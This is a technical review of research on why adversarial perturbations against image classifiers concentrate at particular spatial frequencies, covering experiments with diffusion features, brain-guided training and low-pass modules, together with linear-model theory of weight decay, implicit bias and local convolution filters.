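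Its robustness was much less impressive: it resisted small perturbations better than a standardly trained network, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones. The study kept the model's internal noise fixed during the attack, because random noise can make a classifier look more robust than it is. It reports that an earlier classifier built on diffusion features had a published accuracy of 46.0% under attack, which fell to 17.3% when the attack accounted for the randomness.

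The published spectra show only shape, and two networks can have spectra of the same shape even if one is far more sensitive at every frequency. A network whose spectrum resembles a robust network's is therefore not necessarily as robust.

The same study then used diffusion features to improve adversarial training by encouraging the classifier's internal representation of each attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of the original. As a control, it used features from an ordinary classifier that had the same design as the diffusion model's encoder and was trained on equally noisy images.

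| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with one million synthetic images | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Change in the gradient's frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| No added target | 63.35% | Baseline |
| Matched to diffusion features | 64.09% | Smaller overall, most of all at low frequencies |
| Matched to features of the noise-trained classifier | 62.62% | Larger at middle and high frequencies |

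The more robust network was less sensitive than the baseline mainly at low frequencies, where most of the baseline's sensitivity lay. This fits poorly with the idea that robustness grows as a network relies more on low frequencies. Once adversarial training has removed most of the sensitivity to fine detail, further gains may have to come from reducing sensitivity at low frequencies. The gain in robustness was under one point, though, so this result is only suggestive.

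Yin and colleagues found that training on noise makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies. The last row does not necessarily contradict this, because they tested the noise-trained network itself, while this control tested a second network trained to imitate one. The noise-trained network could be insensitive to high frequencies without the second network acquiring that insensitivity.

### Networks trained to match brain recordings

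*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tests the causal question more directly. It starts from seven networks that gained robustness by learning to match brain activity while they learned to classify photographs. The training encouraged each network's second-to-last layer to match brain-scan recordings of people looking at images. Each network's recordings came from one region along the pathway that the brain uses to recognise objects. The controls were a network trained without brain data, one matched to random noise, and two matched to recordings that had been shuffled between images.

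Matching later regions of the pathway gave more robustness than matching earlier ones. The study measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the L∞ budget. For each octave band, it then correlated the gain in robustness across networks with the change in the band's share of PGD perturbation power. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order.

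| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Earlier research calls the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image the "human channel", because noise in this band severely disrupts object recognition in people, while noise elsewhere has little effect. Judging only by the correlations, networks may become robust by relying less on the finest detail and more on the human channel and the lowest frequencies.

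These correlations are strong, but they come from only about ten networks. The shares in each network also add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall in another. And the correlations can't show whether the frequencies caused the robustness or whether matching the brain data caused both.

The study therefore trained new networks to rely more on a chosen frequency band, without using brain data. It replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only that band kept its structure. In the other bands, it scrambled each wave's phase (the position of its peaks and troughs) but left its strength unchanged. It trained five networks from scratch for each condition.

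The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had moved towards the chosen bands, but the effects on robustness didn't match the correlations:

- Pushing networks towards the human channel made them *less* robust, and a stronger push did more harm.
- Pushing them towards low frequencies made little difference. The results section reports robustness equal to the baseline or slightly better, while the methods section describes it as equal or lower.
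- Pushing them towards both bands at once also made them less robust than the baseline.

The human-channel test may have targeted the wrong band. The formula centres the band that kept its structure at 4.5 octaves, or about 23 cycles per image, which is below the channel's lower edge. The formula could be an error in the text, since the measured spectra did rise in the intended range. If it is correct, the training mostly favoured the octave below the channel.

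The result for low frequencies is more secure because it comes from a comparison that used the same training recipe as the brain-guided networks. Two networks trained to favour low frequencies shifted their spectra about two and four times as far as the brain-guided ones. The first was no more robust than any of the seven brain-guided networks. The second was about as robust as the network matched to brain area LO, even though that network's low-frequency share had barely changed.

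A large change in frequency therefore improved robustness only slightly, while brain guidance improved it as much or more with a much smaller change in frequency. The study concludes that the change in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, though a preference for low frequencies may contribute a little. Scrambling the band below 3.5 cycles per image reduced robustness more than scrambling the human channel did, so low-frequency structure in the training images seems to help somewhat.

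The study shows that a shift towards low frequencies can't be used as a measure of robustness. It doesn't directly show why adversarial training works, because none of these networks were adversarially trained.

### Training on low frequencies alone

In the paper that called high-frequency noise a "consensus", Zhang and colleagues favoured low frequencies more drastically, by removing all the others. They retrained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet images that kept only the frequencies below some radius. They then used PGD, confined to the same frequencies, to attack both the retrained network and a standard one.

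| Frequencies kept, cycles per image | Retrained network, no attack | Retrained network, under attack | Standard network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52.0% | 0.5% | 31.1% |
| 0–25 | 66.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 0–65 | 72.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0–145 | 73.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on low frequencies alone makes a network less robust. The first row compares the two networks under different conditions, so it supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The retrained network received only frequencies up to 10 cycles per image, so the attacker controlled all the information the network could use. The standard network evidently received complete images, since its accuracy under attack was 31.1%, far above its 4.6% on unattacked images filtered to the same band. It could still use all the higher frequencies, which the attacker barely changed.

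A fairer comparison lets the attacker perturb all the frequencies that each network uses. Under this attack, the standard network's accuracy is about 0.1% and the retrained network's is 0.2% to 0.7%. Training on low frequencies alone therefore gave no useful robustness, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it did harm. The lack of robustness matters more for defences, because a network that had never seen high frequencies should have been hard to fool if they were the source of the vulnerability.

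Zhang and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks using only frequencies missing from their training images. The network trained on frequencies up to 10 cycles per image had 0% accuracy under this attack. This seems to contradict Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks became insensitive to high frequencies after training without them. But they measured that insensitivity in the highest-frequency block, while this attack could use frequencies just above the cut-off. The attack also leaked some energy into the band that the network relied on, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such leakage can have large effects.

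In their explanation, low frequencies don't protect a standard network because high frequencies can override them. Several spider classes in ImageNet look alike at low frequencies. Given only those frequencies, a standard network assigned the examples to one class, then classified them correctly as higher frequencies were added back. Likewise, when the network could recognise an attacked image from low frequencies alone, adding the disturbed higher frequencies changed its decision. Attacks confined to low frequencies also disturbed the network's use of higher ones, while high-frequency attacks hardly affected its use of low ones.

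This account is consistent with the failure of plain filtering. A network may contain fairly stable low-frequency evidence and still be easy to fool, because its final decision also depends on other evidence. However, the examples are individual classes and images, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Favouring low frequencies during adversarial training

A preference for low frequencies might still help when it is added to adversarial training instead of replacing it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a module that works inside the network, on the grids of activations known as feature maps. The module splits a feature map x into a low-frequency part x̂ and the remainder, then recombines them:

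$$\alpha\,\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}).$$

The network learns a weight α for each channel, limited to between 0.5 and 1, so the low-frequency part never gets less weight than the remainder. Bu and colleagues placed the modules near the end of each stage of the network, where they had found high-frequency content builds up. They also lowered the cut-off gradually during training, so the network could use a wide range of frequencies at first and a narrower one later.

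The table compares networks with and without the module on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES and AWP are variants of adversarial training.

| Network and training | Accuracy without attack: before → after adding the module | Accuracy under AutoAttack: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 85.13% → 82.90% | 47.42% → 49.26% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.43% → 82.12% | 49.55% → 49.93% |
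| ResNet-18, AWP | 82.66% → 82.84% | 50.21% → 51.28% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD training | 85.32% → 85.97% | 51.43% → 51.87% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.72% → 84.63% | 52.30% → 52.88% |
| Wide ResNet, AWP | 85.57% → 85.15% | 53.90% → 55.18% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain came with a 2.2-point loss of accuracy on unmodified images, so it may partly reflect the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Some of the other comparisons showed no such loss. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so it is less likely that the module merely hid the gradient from the attacker.

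These gains are small compared with those from adversarial training itself, which raises accuracy under a strong attack from near zero to about 50%. They also concern frequencies in the network's feature maps rather than in the image. A feature map records where in the image the network has detected some pattern, and the pattern can be fine texture. If a whole lawn triggers a detector for blades of grass, the feature map is smooth even though the detector responds to high frequencies in the image. A network with this module could therefore favour smooth feature maps and still be sensitive to fine detail in its input.

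## Mathematical explanations of the spectrum

Mathematical analysis can explain how the training images, the training method and the network's design each affect which frequencies fool a network, but it doesn't show that perturbations must be high-frequency. The proofs cover linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so they offer possible mechanisms for real classifiers but no guarantees.

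### A linear model with three waves

An invented example, simpler than any published theory, shows how data and training can move the peak of the spectrum. Suppose that images contain only three waves, at frequencies k = 1, 4 and 16, and belong to one of two equally common classes. Each wave's amplitude varies independently and follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Its variance σ_k² is the same in both classes, but the class averages differ by Δ_k. The most accurate classifier adds up the amplitudes with the weights

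$$w_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

and compares the total with a threshold. As in any linear model, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has the spectrum of the weights, so its energy at each frequency is proportional to w_k².

Let σ_k² = 1/k², because natural images have less energy at higher frequencies.

| Difference between class averages | Training noise | Weights at k = 1, 4, 16 | Share of perturbation energy at k = 1, 4, 16 |
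|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | None | 1, 4, 16 | 0.4%, 6%, 94% |
| 1/k³ | None | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 94%, 6%, 0.4% |
| 1/k | Variance 0.1 | 0.91, 1.54, 0.60 | 23%, 67%, 10% |

When the class averages differ by 1/k, they are one standard deviation apart for every wave, so all three waves distinguish the classes equally well. The perturbation is still mostly high-frequency, because the finest wave varies so little between images that a tiny change makes it look like the other class. If the averages differ by 1/k³ instead, the images have the same variances but the perturbation is mostly low-frequency. So the images' energy spectrum alone doesn't determine the perturbation's spectrum.

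Adding noise of variance 0.1 at each frequency during training changes the weights to Δ_k/(σ_k² + 0.1). This noise far exceeds the finest wave's own variance of 0.004 and moves the peak to k = 4. It also increases the distance from each class average to the boundary from 0.09 to 0.35, but accuracy on noise-free images falls from 81% to 75%.

Adversarial training with an L2 budget gives weights of the same form, with a constant that depends on ε in place of the noise variance. The form is the same because the attacker can lower the correct class's score by ε‖w‖, which penalizes large weights. It therefore suppresses waves with little variance, whatever their frequency. This is consistent with the shift towards low frequencies that Yin and colleagues measured, and with its reversal when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the images' frequencies.

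The model leaves out a lot:

- A real network's gradient changes from image to image, whereas these weights are fixed.
- Photographs of two classes may hardly differ in their average amplitudes. A cat can appear anywhere in the frame, and moving it shifts the peaks and troughs of every wave, so a network has to recognise combinations of waves.
- A two-dimensional image has many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones, which adds to the high-frequency total.
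- L∞ attacks take signs, which changes the spectrum.
- The classifier can choose each weight freely, so the network's design plays no part.

### Weight decay and the spectrum of the images

In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) derive a similar formula from weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to the training loss. They analyse a linear convolutional network whose filters are as large as the image. Such a filter multiplies each wave by a number and doesn't mix waves of different frequencies, so they can study the network one frequency at a time.

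For a single layer with a squared-error loss, and images whose waves are uncorrelated, they find

$$v_k \approx \frac{\tau_k}{\lambda+\tau_k}\,v_k^{\text{LS}},$$

where v_k is the network's sensitivity to wave k, τ_k is the variance of the training images at that frequency, λ is the strength of the penalty, and v_k^LS is the sensitivity without a penalty. If τ_k is much larger than λ, the penalty has little effect. If it is much smaller, the sensitivity shrinks almost to zero.

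Godfrey and colleagues conclude that training makes convolutional networks most sensitive to the frequencies most prevalent in the images, which are low for photographs. The formula doesn't quite imply this, because the shrinkage factor falls with frequency but the unpenalised sensitivity may rise. In the three-wave example with class differences of 1/k, a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the same weights as the training noise did, and these peak at the middle frequency.

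*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) found that the first layer of real convolutional networks is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, and is insensitive to very low and very high ones. The paper compares this with whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Whitening makes sensitivity inversely proportional to the input's variance at each frequency, as long as that variance is much larger than the noise. Later layers can amplify or suppress what the first layer passes on, so the first layer's sensitivity doesn't show which frequencies the whole network is vulnerable to.

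The more layers a network has, the more weight decay favours solutions that use few frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues therefore predicted that sensitivity would follow the images' spectrum more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay. They measured sensitivity as the average size of the gradient along each Fourier wave. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They also made high-pass versions of both datasets by removing waves with at most 8 cycles per image along both axes.

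Nonlinear networks with 32×32 filters behaved as predicted on both versions of CIFAR-10. The results for VGG networks were mixed. Sensitivity generally fell as frequency rose after training on ordinary images, but the deepest networks were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies. The predictions could fail for networks with residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. They also failed under a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give related images similar representations.

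The prediction for CIFAR-10 also conflicts with the results of Maiya and colleagues, who found that high frequencies did the most damage when they attacked standardly trained networks. Residual connections might explain the conflict for their ResNet-18, but VGG-16, which has none, showed the same trend. The average gradient on unmodified images may not reliably indicate what an optimised attack can exploit. Godfrey and colleagues themselves warn that gradients capture only a very small part of robustness.

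### Why the spectrum changes during training

Training time can move the peak as well. In linear regression, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the images vary most. Godfrey and colleagues give the standard formula, which for uncorrelated waves and weights that start at zero is

$$w_k(t) = \left(1-e^{-\tau_k t}\right)w_k(\infty),$$

where t is training time in suitable units. Applying it to the three-wave example with class differences of 1/k, and ignoring the correlations that the classes themselves create between waves, gives the following weights.

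| Training time | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 10.11 |
| Fully trained | 1.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

The perturbation starts out mostly low-frequency and ends up mostly high-frequency, although the data never change. Stopping early has an effect similar to weight decay.

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, saw the same shift in a real network. They saved a ResNet-18 at several points while it learned CIFAR-10, and attacked each saved version with PGD. Early in training, the perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency. As accuracy improved, they became smaller and moved towards higher frequencies. The experiment used only one network and one dataset, and the shift might stop early or not happen on a dataset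 whose fine detail is less useful.

The result could also explain part of the difference between datasets, since Maiya and colleagues trained their standard CIFAR-10 network for much longer than their TinyImageNet network.

Ortega Caro and colleagues connect their result with the "frequency principle", the finding that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. This principle doesn't by itself imply that perturbations should be low-frequency, even for briefly trained networks, because it usually concerns how rapidly a network's *output* changes as its input changes, not how rapidly brightness changes across an image. For example, suppose a classifier's score is the amplitude of the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) in its input. The score is linear in the amplitude, so it is a very smooth function of the input, yet the perturbation that changes it most efficiently has the highest possible spatial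 frequency. The regression formula is a better explanation of the ResNet-18 result, because it refers to waves in the image.

### What gradient descent prefers in convolutional networks

Many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the same training images. A training procedure tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, without an explicit penalty favoring them, and this tendency is called its implicit bias.

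*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of linear network. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network uses filters instead, except in the last layer, which is fully connected. Both can represent every linear classifier, so any difference between the trained classifiers comes from the training.

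Write β for the trained classifier's weights and β̂ for their Fourier transform. The fully connected network converges to the direction that has the smallest L2 norm of β among classifiers giving every training image a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Depth makes no difference. For a convolutional network with L layers, the corresponding problem is

$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\quad\text{such that}\quad y_n\,\beta^\top x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for every } n,$$

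where x_n is a training image and y_n is +1 or −1 according to its class. With two layers, the network minimises the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, which favours solutions that use few frequencies. Greater depth strengthens this preference, although for more than two layers the proof only shows that training reaches a stationary point, which may not be the minimum.

The theorem applies only when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the filters are as wide as the input, and the network has a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues also assume that the loss falls to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction.

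The bias in this result exaggerates amplitude differences already in the data, whether the larger amplitude is at a high or a low frequency. Suppose that an image has an amplitude of 2 in a low-frequency wave and 1 in a high-frequency wave, and that the only image of the other class is its negative. The fully connected network converges to weights in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. The two-layer convolutional network puts all its weight on the low-frequency wave, with a value of 0.5. If the high-frequency wave had the larger amplitude, it would get all the weight instead.

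*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this theorem to show that two-layer linear convolutional networks are maximally robust to attacks with a limit on the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient. Such an attack can lower the score by at most that limit times the sum of the magnitudes of the network's own Fourier coefficients, and training has minimised this sum. In the example, the attacker must change each wave by 2 to fool the convolutional network, compared with 1.67 for the fully connected one. Under an ordinary L2 limit the order reverses, with a margin of 2 for the convolutional network and 2.24 for the fully connected one. Which design looks more robust therefore depends on the norm, even when both networks learn from the same images.

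### The local-filter theory

Gunasekar and colleagues left open the case of filters narrower than the image. Most convolutional networks use such filters, often only three pixels wide. Ortega Caro and colleagues propose that these local filters bias networks towards high-frequency features, and that this bias leads to high-frequency adversarial perturbations. They call this the Implicit Fourier Regularization hypothesis.

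The uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis implies that a filter that is narrow in space cannot confine its energy to a narrow range of frequencies. This principle is the basis for a theorem that, in linear networks, concentrating each filter in space increases the share of high-frequency energy in the combined filter.

The published proof doesn't establish this. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the energy that a narrow filter must have outside any given frequency range. It doesn't imply that this energy rises whenever a filter gets narrower, and it applies to high ranges as well as low ones. In one dimension, the filter (1, 2, 1) is only three pixels wide but has 92% of its energy below 0.25 cycles per pixel. Applying it twice raises this share to 98.5%. To extend the argument from one filter to several, the proof relies on an inequality that would cap the 98.5% share at about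 85%, so the inequality doesn't hold for energy shares.

The theorem also leaves out the fully connected last layer, which can give any wave a weight close to zero and so cancel what the earlier layers let through.

A more defensible version of the theory is that small filters *spread* sensitivity across frequencies. This moves some sensitivity upwards when the images favour low frequencies, as Ortega Caro and colleagues describe, and should move some downwards when the images favour high frequencies.

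### Tests of the theory

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks with one or three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them using PGD at 8/255. The perturbations had more high-frequency content for networks with local filters than for networks with full-size filters. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share of the networks' weights fell as the filters widened from 3 to 32 pixels, and depth made the difference larger.

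They also tested "locally connected" networks, which have equally small filters but learn a separate filter for each position in the image. Perturbations for these networks contained less high-frequency energy than those for convolutional networks. The effect therefore seems to require both small filters and the reuse of the same filter across the image. The uncertainty principle doesn't explain why reuse matters, since it applies to each small filter whether or not it is reused.

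In a linear model under an L2 budget, the weights and perturbations should have the same spectrum, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest the correlations were weak because a successful attack needs only some of the features a network has learned. The L∞ budget probably weakened them too, because the best L∞ perturbation of a linear model depends only on the signs of the weights.

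Four years later, the same team published an expanded version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024). It compared the designs on five datasets by their half-power frequency, the frequency below which half the energy lies. Local filters gave a higher half-power frequency than full-size filters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but not on MNIST or FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The abstract describes the effect as independent of the training dataset, but the MNIST and FashionMNIST results contradict this. The discussion more accurately limits the effect to data with significant useful high-frequency information.

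Even that condition needs care, because the 2020 version says that MNIST has no useful high-frequency information, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that MNIST does contain such information and that standard networks ignore it.

In another experiment, the team hid a class-identifying signal in one frequency band of every CIFAR-10 training and test image. The table shows test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers.

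| Network | No signal | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Local filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

All of these networks could in principle represent a classifier that reads the hidden signal, so the large differences between them come from what each design makes easy to learn. These differences are the best evidence for an effect of architecture. Only the rows can be compared with one another, because the low-frequency signal was 1,000 times as strong as the high-frequency one, to allow for the greater energy of images at low frequencies. Training time was also limited, and gradient descent learns low-variance waves slowly, so networks with full-size filters might have needed longer.

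An earlier version of the test scattered the signal over random frequencies. When the signal occupied 10% of frequencies instead of 20%, the accuracy of a linear network with full-size filters rose from 70.3% to 79.6%, while that of a fully connected linear network fell from 53.3% to 45.3%. This supports the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, because a preference for solutions with few frequencies would produce this pattern.

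Vision transformers use few convolutions, so they can help test the role of convolution in modern networks. On CIFAR-10, their perturbations had more low-frequency energy than those of a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Smaller patches gave higher frequencies. Transformers process every patch with the same weights, which amounts to a convolution, and giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. But at the perturbation budget tested, PGD still fooled the transformers at least 99.7% of the time, regardless of patch size or whether patches shared weights.

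Caro and colleagues found the same order among pre-trained ImageNet models, with perturbations highest in frequency for convolutional networks, lower for transformers and in between for hybrids. Chen and colleagues report that middle and high frequencies do the most harm to convolutional networks, and low and middle frequencies to transformers. Pre-trained models often differ in training data and methods as well as design, so the ImageNet comparison is less well controlled than the one on CIFAR-10. Removing convolutions also does not guarantee vulnerability to low frequencies, since the CLIP models that resisted low-frequency attacks were transformers.

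### Do data and architecture compete?

The two kinds of explanation are mostly complementary. The images determine which waves can separate the classes and how large a change each one needs. The network's design and training method affect which of those waves it learns to use, and how strongly. This would explain why local filters raised the frequencies on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, and why the frequency swap moved the margins without mirroring them exactly.

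The data seem to affect the spectrum more than the architecture does, at least where researchers have changed the data directly. The frequency swap reversed the perturbations' spectrum even in a DenseNet-121, which has small filters. If the architecture strongly favored high frequencies, the perturbations on ordinary images should not have been mostly low-frequency. The architectural experiments compare designs with each other, and a convolutional network can have higher-frequency perturbations than a transformer even when the perturbations of both are mainly low-frequency. Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, even though those networks were convolutional.

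The accounts conflict only in their strongest forms, where one claims that the data alone determine the margins and the other claims that the effect of architecture does not depend on the dataset. The hidden-signal test is evidence against the first claim, because networks with different architectures learned different waves from the same images. The results on MNIST and FashionMNIST are evidence against the second.

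Godfrey and colleagues found that their networks stayed sensitive to the lowest frequencies even after training on images that contained none. The random starting weights don't explain this, since many of the untrained networks were less sensitive to those frequencies than the trained ones. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that nonlinearities, small filters and pooling are responsible. Small filters aren't the whole cause, though, because the same thing happened in nonlinear networks with 32×32 filters. The result bears on which version of the local-filter theory is right, because a bias towards high frequencies can't explain sensitivity to the lowest ones, but a tendency to spread sensitivity across frequencies could.

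Training networks with small and full-size filters on both ordinary and frequency-swapped images would help settle the question. If small filters inherently favour high frequencies, they should raise the perturbations' frequencies on both sets of images. If they only spread sensitivity, they should raise the frequencies on ordinary images and lower them on swapped ones.
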